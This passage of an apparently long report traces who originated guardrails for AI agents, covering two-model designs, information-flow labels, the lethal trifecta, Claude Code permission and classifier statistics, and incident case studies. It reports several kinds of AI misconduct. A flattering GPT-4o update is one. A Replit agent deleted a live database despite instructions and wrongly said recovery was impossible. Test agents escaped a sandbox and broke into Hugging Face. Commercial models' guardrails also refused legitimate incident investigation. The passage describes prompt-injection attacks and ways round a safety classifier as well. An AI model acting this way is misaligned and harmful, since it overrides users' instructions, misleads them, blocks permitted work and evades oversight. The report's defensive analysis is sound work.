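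Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit Willison with the two-model pattern and treat map-reduce as a special case of it. Their affiliations include Google, IBM, Swisscom, the start-up Invariant Labs and several universities. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, is the closest to a deployer, but a list of affiliations doesn't show who contributed which idea.

The patterns suit deployers better than developers. A shop knows that its customer-service bot only has to find an order or point people to the password page, so it can limit the bot to a fixed list of actions. OpenAI sells an assistant that is supposed to do almost anything, and the same limit would remove much of what makes it attractive.

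The software company ConductorOne has described how it adapted the two-model design for agents that approve or refuse people's requests for access to systems. Quarantined agents summarise what people write, and privileged agents make the decision by filling in blanks in a fixed template. The company says it departed from Willison's version. If free-text summaries reach the privileged agents, the departure is risky, because a summary can carry an attacker's instruction. The template presumably limits what such an instruction could achieve.

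### How Google and Microsoft adopted the design

Google appears to have been the first developer to put part of the two-model design into a product. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced a "User Alignment Critic" for the agent in Google's browser. The critic is a second model that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request and can veto the action. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker writes that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic.

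Chrome's design only partly follows Willison's, because its planning model reads web pages, while the planning model in Willison's design never reads untrusted text. Chrome therefore relies on a critic to judge whether the resulting action makes sense. This lets Chrome's agent react to ordinary websites, but without CaMeL's guarantee.

Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same critic as partly inspired by Google DeepMind's CaMeL research but dropped the earlier credit to the dual-LLM pattern. A reader relying on that announcement alone would conclude that the whole idea came from inside Google.

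Microsoft researchers Salem, Tople and colleagues (2025) designed FIDES, which labels everything an agent reads as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels stay with the information wherever it goes, and software checks them before the agent uses a tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it to a quarantined model.

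Labels can also list the people who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see it, has written as well. A reply that draws on both messages may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

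The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco on its own. The same check that stops an attacker also stops an honest leak.

However, FIDES relies on programmers to label tools, and it treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Also, once the agent has read one untrusted message, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the programmer removes the message, so FIDES may block many harmless actions.

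Labeling the data takes a deployer's local knowledge, because Microsoft can't know which of a hospital's databases contain text that patients typed. FIDES is therefore close to a toolkit in von Hippel's sense. Crediting FIDES to Microsoft is accurate for the mechanism but leaves out the deployer's labels, which may take as much thought.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's other influential idea was a warning that needed no software. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he wrote that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. He was writing for people who connect their own tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. Tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and no vendor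 can check every combination.

His main example came from a demonstration by Invariant Labs, the start-up behind part of the design-patterns paper. An agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, read a public message containing hidden instructions and then published details of its owner's private projects. Microsoft later worked with GitHub, which it owns, on labels that would block this attack. The labels mark files and messages from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as private, and an agent that has read both may not post in public. Microsoft's account uses the blogger's phrase for the general problem, "lethal trifecta", without crediting him, and attributes the demonstration to unnamed "researchers".

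The idea behind the trifecta is older than its name. Willison wrote in a 2023 post that a model which mixes untrusted content with private data must not produce links or images that point to external sites. Developers were also acting on much the same idea before it had a name. Willison lists 14 leaks in products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed nearly all of the leaks he has collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

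A similar but even older rule, Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, dates from 2019. It tells programmers who work on the open-source browser behind Chrome to choose no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Alex Russell told Willison about the resemblance, and Willison shared it with his readers in *Chromium Docs* in August 2025.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) credited both as inspirations. Under Meta's rule, an agent may do no more than two of these in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or some equally reliable check must be in place. Meta's third condition is broader than Willison's, which covered only communication, so the rule also prevents some damage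 that doesn't involve theft.

Each way of following the rule has a drawback, as Meta's example of an email assistant shows. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, but then it would ignore new customers. It could work without private data, but then it could do little. Or it could ask for approval before writing to anyone new, which brings back the requests that people stop reading.

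Willison liked the rule but soon found a weakness. In an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that the rule treats an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no private data, although such an agent may still do harm. The objection seems right, since a stranger could get the agent to post abuse under its owner's name. Meta concedes that its rule does not cover spam or agents' own mistakes, which would include deleting uncommitted work.

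Meta's examples are hypothetical, so its announcement is better evidence that Meta adopted the idea as advice than that it uses the idea in its products. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, applies a similar idea by limiting the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. Willison connects the mode with the trifecta, but the passages he quotes from OpenAI don't mention him, and OpenAI could have arrived at the same fix from its own history of leaks. The mode is optional, and OpenAI's head of security says it sacrifices some functions and is meant for people at higher risk.

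### Designs that began with developers and large suppliers

Developers have led on defences inside the model. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 OpenAI researchers described training a model to rank instructions by their source. The system instructions, which usually come from the deployer, outrank the user's text, and both outrank anything the model reads on a web page. This training doesn't restrict which tasks the agent can attempt, and it requires no work from the deployer. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it provides no guarantee, because the model may still misjudge a cleverly written attack.

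Preamble also says that, after finding the flaw in 2022, it designed a way to mark text as "trusted" or "untrusted" so that a model could separate commands from data. That would be about two years before OpenAI's paper. OpenAI didn't necessarily take the idea from Preamble, since Willison asked for much the same separation in September 2022. Anyone who knew how databases prevent SQL injection might have thought of it, but only a developer could train GPT to apply it.

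Alongside the critic, Google's Chrome team produced its own design, called "Agent Origin Sets". Browsers already keep websites apart, so that a page in one tab can't read a bank account in another, but an agent that moves between sites could carry data across that barrier. Parker describes how the design restricts the agent to sites that matter for the task, with one list of sites it may read and a shorter list where it may also click and type. A checker that never sees web content decides which sites belong on the lists. The first release kept only the list of sites where the agent may act, because Google wanted to see how often the limits got in people's way. The older idea of keeping sites apart came from the company's own browser, and the same team designed and shipped the new version.

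Large suppliers also give away guardrails for others to run. In April 2023, the chip maker NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, which lets deployers write rules for what a chatbot may discuss and do. Meta followed in December 2023 with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text under a policy the deployer writes. These classifiers work with any model, but like Anthropic's they need extra computing and make mistakes. The suppliers probably profit from giving these tools away, since companies that feel safer using AI will buy more chips or use more models.

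### Who is behind the open-source tools

Much open-source software comes from suppliers rather than users. Examples include NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall, Meta's system for coordinating protections around an agent. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to other companies' tools, and its own researchers led the project.

Shreya Rajpal started Guardrails AI, an open-source library for checking a model's output against rules, in 2023 and built a start-up around it. The company benefits from selling products based on the library, so under von Hippel's rule it is a supplier. People outside a start-up can contribute to its code, but a list of contributors isn't enough to tell how much users have done, because account names, as on the jailbreak forums, don't show where people work or why they took part.

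### The origins compared

| Design | First statement | First working version | First adoption by a developer | Recent use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Willison, April 2023 | CaMeL, 2025 | Chrome, December 2025, in part | Option in Microsoft's Agent Framework | User |
| CaMeL | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Same paper | Chrome, December 2025, in part | Chrome, August 2026, in part | Developer and academics |
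| FIDES | Microsoft, May 2025 | Same paper | Microsoft, May 2026 | Experimental | Large supplier |
| Lethal trifecta | Willison, June 2025 | None needed | Meta, October 2025, as advice | Term in use at Microsoft | User |
| Agents Rule of Two | Meta, October 2025 | None needed | Meta, October 2025 | Published advice | Developer |
| Agent Origin Sets | Google, December 2025 | Chrome, December 2025 | Chrome, December 2025 | Chrome, August 2026 | Developer |
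| Ranking instructions by source | Preamble, 2022, by its own account | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | Part of model training | Disputed |
| Llama Guard | Meta, December 2023 | Meta, December 2023 | Meta, December 2023 | On Meta's list of protections, October 2025 | Developer |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA, April 2023 | NVIDIA, April 2023 | NVIDIA, April 2023 | Toolkit for deployers | Large supplier |

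The two-model design took 32 months to get from Willison's post to a partial version in Chrome. The trifecta reached Meta in four and a half months, probably because a rule of thumb needs no engineering. Designs that start inside a developer can reach a product at once, as Agent Origin Sets did, but Microsoft took a year to turn FIDES from a paper into an experimental feature.

Users account for two of the nine designs, both from the same person. This is not a reliable estimate of users' overall share, because the table includes only designs with a published, dated description and omits ideas that nobody adopted. Most of the nine also concern prompt injection, which people discuss more openly than most failures.

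Willison's contributions are also unusually easy to trace because he dates his posts, invents searchable names, and credits readers such as Russell whose suggestions would otherwise have vanished. Suppose that in 2023 a bank engineer noticed that an agent could both read customers' email and send its own, and removed its ability to send. That engineer would have applied the trifecta two years before it had a name, and no history would mention it. There may be many such engineers. Microsoft says that most agents in production rely either on a defensive instruction to the model or on a homemade list of what the agent may do. Microsoft was promoting a replacement for both, so it had reason to stress how crude they are, but if homemade lists are that common, deployers have designed many guardrails without publishing them.

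## Usage data and experiments on how people oversee AI agents

Published histories rarely mention the lists users make of what an agent may do, but a developer can count these lists in its usage data. Anthropic has published such counts for Claude Code, along with an experiment on how well people judge an agent's requests for permission. Together, they cover how Anthropic chose a cautious default, users changed it, and Anthropic then replaced it.

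### How users changed the default

Under Claude Code's original default, users accepted nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% when it introduced auto mode in March 2026, and 97% in August. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. They may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code.

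By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without prompting the user. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

An allow-rule can be sensible. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, almost never turned the permission checks off. Instead, he allowed specific commands he knew were safe on his machine, such as those that build and test a program. Many users allowed much more. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files too. It is unclear whether those percentages refer to all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only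 to users with rules, in which case about half did.

Other users turned the checks off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, in which Claude Code never asks for approval, and 62% of users had tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Claude Code also had a sandbox, which confines the agent to part of the computer. Bypass mode takes no work, but Anthropic acknowledges that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

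These changes made the agent more convenient and probably more dangerous, and none of them was a safety fix. But Anthropic learned from them that its safeguard was failing in practice. In a sense, the users who changed their settings discovered the problem, though they weren't trying to report it.

### Protection that users built

Some users built their own protection. The Git scripts block commands on a list, but no list can cover everything an agent might do. A hook can instead use a second AI model to check whether an action looks safe. Auto mode also works this way, but users had published such hooks well before Anthropic announced it on 24 March 2026.

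The earliest clearly dated example is yifanzz's *Claude Code Boost* (2025), a hook that approves obviously safe actions at once, sends less obvious ones to a language model and always blocks the most destructive commands. Its repository dates from 17 July 2025, eight months before auto mode. Yifan's video *The Complete Claude Code Workflow (90% Skip This)* (2025) linked to the tool four days later and called it an auto-approval tool, which is stronger evidence than the repository date because a repository can start empty. A similar hook, jakehower's *auto-approve*, was available by 26 January 2026. It uses Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and its stated purpose is to reduce approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering too many prompts.

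Scripts that block commands also came first. kenryu42's *Claude Code Safety Net* (2025), now called CC Safety Net, dates from 25 December 2025. kenryu42, a user, links to another user's Reddit post about the accidentally deleted home directory as the reason for writing it.

kenryu42 also explains why Claude Code's existing protections weren't enough. Users could already write rules to forbid a command, but the rules matched its text, so the same deletion written slightly differently would get through. A sandbox would keep the agent inside the project folder but let it destroy uncommitted work there. kenryu42 concedes that the script is easier to get round than a sandbox, because it too only analyses the text of a command. By default, it also lets through commands that it can't interpret.

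These dates don't show that Anthropic copied anyone. Anthropic must have started work on auto mode some time before announcing it, and it had supplied the hooks that made the homemade versions possible. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* teaches users to write hooks that approve routine tests, so either side could have influenced the other. The designs also resemble one another because asking a model about every action is slow and costs money, so almost anyone building such a system would run a cheap check first.

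Dyad, a company that makes software for building apps, arrived at the same arrangement for the agents that review changes to its code. Dyad's *AI-Powered Claude Code Permission Hooks* describes a deployer's design in unusual detail, but it is undated, so it doesn't show who was first. Fixed rules handle Python and commands for GitHub, where Dyad keeps its code, and the GitHub rules alone take up 627 lines. If an action gets past these rules and would normally trigger a prompt, the hook asks Claude Sonnet to rate it green, yellow or red. Green actions go ahead, yellow ones go to a person, and red ones are blocked. Dyad uses the model only as a last resort because it can take up to 25 seconds to answer.

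Dyad's policy rates a force push as green, though this command can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic blocks force pushes over history by default. Both choices may be right, because Dyad can decide what is acceptable in its own project, while Anthropic has to choose a default for people whose history may be irreplaceable. Von Hippel's research would lead us to expect a deployer's design to reflect local knowledge like Dyad's.

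Users can also run a blocking script in bypass mode. According to its release notes, Anthropic fixed a bug in version 2.0.30 that had stopped hooks from running when permission checks were off. Some sessions that started in bypass mode may therefore have had such a script, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these from sessions with no protection.

Whether the approval hooks count as safety fixes depends on what they replaced. They added a check for users who had been in bypass mode but removed one for users who had been reading every prompt carefully. yifanzz advertised less clicking ahead of any safety benefit.

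### How auto mode decides

The same question applies to auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a "middle path" for people who wanted to leave an agent working on a long task and might otherwise have skipped the checks.

Most actions in Claude Code's auto mode never reach its classifier. Claude Code can read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review the edits later. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode ignores the broad ones that many users had written, because they would let through the commands that could do the most damage. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands and anything that affects files outside the project.

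It works in two stages. First, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the action runs. Otherwise, to remove false alarms, the same model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the two together.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
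| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage of auto mode's classifier cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also more than doubled the number of dangerous actions let through. Anthropic gave up some safety for convenience. This choice is easier to defend because users who found auto mode annoying could return to bypass mode, which has no classifier.

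The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page reach it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

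The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Both sets of real actions came from Anthropic's own staff, and the 52 exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier should see, and systems usually do better on cases that helped shape them than on new ones.

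Given this result, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, but acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. How many people were that careful is a separate question.

### What paid testers caught

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

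Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often their decisions differed from auto mode's, so the other figures in the comparison can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

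Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so adding a tired human reviewer to auto mode would achieve very little.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although hasty testers may also have got through more prompts and so made up more of the later group.

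Fatigue can't be the main explanation, though, because fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have assumed that a coding tool wouldn't propose anything harmful. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would help with the decline, but testers would still approve most dangerous commands.

The testers had nothing to lose. They probably would have performed better on their own code, because they would have had a reason to read a command that would delete it. But their performance would have had to improve more than sixfold to match the classifier, and knowing that somebody was evaluating them should already have made them more careful than usual.

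A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment tested whether a reviewer could recognise a bad command. In real work, the same command can be fine in one folder and disastrous in another, and the user often knows which folder is disposable. The classifier's earlier misses were mostly mistakes about what the user wanted. A person has an advantage over the classifier in judging that, but the experiment gave the testers no chance to use it.

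Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but got no work done. The testers are unlikely to have been overcautious, given how readily people approve prompts in ordinary use, but a full comparison needs to count both the dangerous commands approved and the harmless ones refused.

### Evidence from real sessions

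Data from real sessions avoids the problem that testers have nothing at stake. Anthropic analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only data from account holders who had agreed to this. It used a model to rate the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

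Auto mode was still optional, so these users chose their own mode. People doing delicate work on live systems may have stayed with manual approval because the stakes were high. Their sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both methods worked equally well.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many were flagged.

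It is also unclear what counted as manual approval. About half of users had allow-rules, and under a broad rule a harmful command could run in a "manual" session without anyone seeing it. The comparison may therefore reflect how people set up their permissions more than how carefully they read prompts. The result would still matter to Anthropic, which wanted to know whether auto mode was safer than what typical users did.

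Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly assigning new users to one of the two defaults and counting serious harm across all their sessions. Users could still change the setting. Anthropic could easily have run a trial like this during the gradual release of the new default.

Apollo Research, an outside group, also retested the classifier and found that it had improved. The retest included attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't just from memorising examples. But Apollo compared the classifier with an earlier version of itself, so the results can't show whether it is better than a person.

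Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, without the classifier, so there was almost no room for auto mode to improve the result. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

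Willison wrote that he would "love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation. Before the end of August, he shared security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Auto mode had been the default for less than two weeks. As with Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, an outside researcher found a weakness that a paid evaluation had missed.

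### Do experienced users supervise better, or just less?

If people catch so few dangerous commands at a prompt, those who turn the prompts off may lose little, and may even have found a better way to supervise. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code usage published in February 2026, before auto mode existed.

New users (fewer than 50 sessions) let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

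Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, since it sells agents that are more useful when they can work alone for long periods, but the results of the later tester experiment support the conclusion.

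The figures don't prove that individuals changed their habits. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to leave the agent alone from the start. Anthropic also notes that new users approved actions one by one partly because that was the default, and that experienced users may have interrupted more because they attempted harder work.

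The greater use of auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Auto-approval rose from 20% to 40%, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9%. If all sessions had the same number of turns and the interruption rate for each type of session stayed fixed, auto-approval alone could explain the rise only if people interrupted at a rate of about 21% in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. That gap is very wide, so something else probably also changed, such as the difficulty of the tasks or the users' sense of when to step in.

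In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Most of these users seem to have been supervising the quality of the work.

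Interrupting an agent is a good way to oversee it, but only when problems develop slowly or someone can reverse them. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who notices five minutes later loses five minutes of work. But a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it.

Most agent actions seem to be reversible. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would take about four that it couldn't undo.

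People are also probably not watching during the longest turns. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor study by Jellyfish Research, found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

The agent initiated some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 11% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it was asking for approval or confirmation before acting. This check depends on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so an overeager agent that is sure it has understood the request won't ask.

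People don't always intervene more as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff apparently intervened less because there was less to correct.

Experienced users seem to have developed a reasonable way to steer an agent's work, but not a way to prevent sudden damage. Calling their decision to turn off the approval prompts a lapse is a little harsh. If a typical reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, turning the prompts off lets through about 16% more of them, which is a real increase but small compared with the number that already got through. These users also invented little in von Hippel's sense, since Anthropic had supplied both the auto-approve setting and the means of interrupting. They changed how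 they worked with the agent, but no published figure shows that this made harm rarer. Anthropic could check by counting how often users interrupted a harmful action before it finished.

### After Anthropic's redesign

Auto mode replaced some deployers' own arrangements. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Auto mode's classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Garner Health no longer relies on its staff's handmade lists of permitted commands. Anthropic reports both cases as customer successes, so its examples would leave out companies that tried auto mode and gave it up.

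Anthropic continued to add specific protections, much as the script writers had done. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that auto mode would ask before a forced deletion whose target it couldn't work out from the command. Anthropic also lets organisations that deploy the agent set their own "hard deny" rules for actions they consider too dangerous, and these rules stop an action even if the user asks for it.

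Users have continued to build their own tools around auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, lists a hook that runs when the classifier refuses an action and can tell the agent it may try again. This lets users override some of the developer's caution, which can correct mistaken refusals but can also let harmful actions through. Other users have added more protection. *cc-safe-setup*, a collection of hooks, lists the accidents it is meant to prevent, including one in which auto mode reportedly approved deleting all of a user's SSH keys, the files programmers use to log in to other computers.

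Older blocking scripts are still maintained and downloaded. CC Safety Net released a new version on 11 November 2026, three months after auto mode became the default, and recorded about 148,000 downloads a month. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often install the same software repeatedly. CC Safety Net also works with coding agents from OpenAI, Google and GitHub, so some of the demand is unrelated to Claude Code. A programmer who uses several companies' agents can apply one set of rules to all of them, a feature Anthropic has little commercial reason to provide.

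## Incident reports: who noticed the failure and who repaired it

Incident reports describe failures that nobody prevented, unlike Anthropic's experiment, which counted the dangerous commands that a reviewer stopped. The better reports give dates and names, so a reader can often work out who noticed a failure and who repaired it.

Two large public collections record AI incidents. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts news stories and other reports from anyone. Editors group the reports about each event and name the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news and sort them by features such as industry and type of harm. Neither collection appears to have a standard field for who discovered a failure or who repaired it. The linked articles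 sometimes include this information, but journalists tend to write soon after an incident, when the repair has barely begun.

No published study appears to have coded AI incidents this way either, so answering the question requires examining individual cases by hand. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 have detailed enough records to attempt this.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

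OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off before its release, though none of them named sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

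By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and reading feedback, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, three days after the release began, it made a first repair by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began the full repair, restoring the previous version, and finished about a day later.

OpenAI lists user feedback among several signals and doesn't say which was decisive. The testers noticed the problem first, but users probably did the most to make it hard to ignore.

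Users had also helped cause the failure. OpenAI had started using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Users' complaints correctly identified the problem, despite misleading results from the ratings and the A/B test. This may be because a flattering answer pleases the person who receives it but alarms someone else who reads it in a screenshot. If so, a developer can collect a lot of feedback from individual conversations and still miss this kind of failure.

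OpenAI changed its release process as well as the model. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let testers' doubts block a release even when A/B results look good, and in some cases to offer new versions to volunteers first. Those volunteers could help find failures before a release, when a mistake affects far fewer people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

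### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit sells a programming service and builds its agent on other companies' models, so it is a deployer. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capitals, to change nothing. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself.

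The agent could do this because Replit gave each app a single database, used for both testing and real customers. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this arrangement. Lemkin complained publicly, and within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced separate databases, better recovery and a mode that limited the agent to planning. NDTV reports that he also offered a refund and promised an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that they still wouldn't enforce a freeze on an app's code.

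Posts on Replit's user forum show that the remedy existed before the customer found the failure, although the evidence above suggests that the deployer designed it in three days. By late January 2025 one user, unable to separate the development and production databases within Replit, had used an outside database service to do it. Another wrote that the agent's direct changes to the database were frightening. In a later thread, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, someone told the others that a Replit employee was already testing separate databases and that they could ask to join the trial. The reply links to a post on X whose identification number encodes the date 2 July 2025, 18 days before Masad's statement of 20 July.

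Users had recognised the danger and built a crude fix nearly six months before the deletion, and Replit apparently had its own version in testing. The incident probably mainly sped up the adoption of separate databases, which Replit's manual now describes as the normal arrangement. Research on user innovation would lead us to expect users to act first. That order isn't evidence that Replit copied them, because programmers have long kept test data apart from live data.

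The changes Replit announced applied to the part of the system it controlled. They limited what the model could damage and gave it better information about recovery, but they did not change the model itself, which had ignored Lemkin's instructions.

### An email that could make Copilot leak data

In early 2025, Aim Security, an Israeli start-up, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Customers had no warning of it, whereas Lemkin could see that his data was gone. A single email could make Copilot leak information the recipient had access to, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw in June, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

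Microsoft's repair took months, while the GPT-4o and Replit repairs took days. Private reports may create less urgency than public complaints, but the comparison is unfair to Microsoft because OpenAI could go back to an earlier model and Replit was already testing a remedy. Aim is a security vendor, but in this case it did the work of an outside researcher.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the failure of an AI system harmed people who weren't customers of that system. OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It had switched off the models' usual safeguards and meant to isolate the test environment from the internet. Agents running on the models got out of the environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

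Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. The company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, and published its account on 16 July. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

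To reconstruct the attack against it, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the guardrails their developers had built against hacking blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which they ran on the company's own machines.

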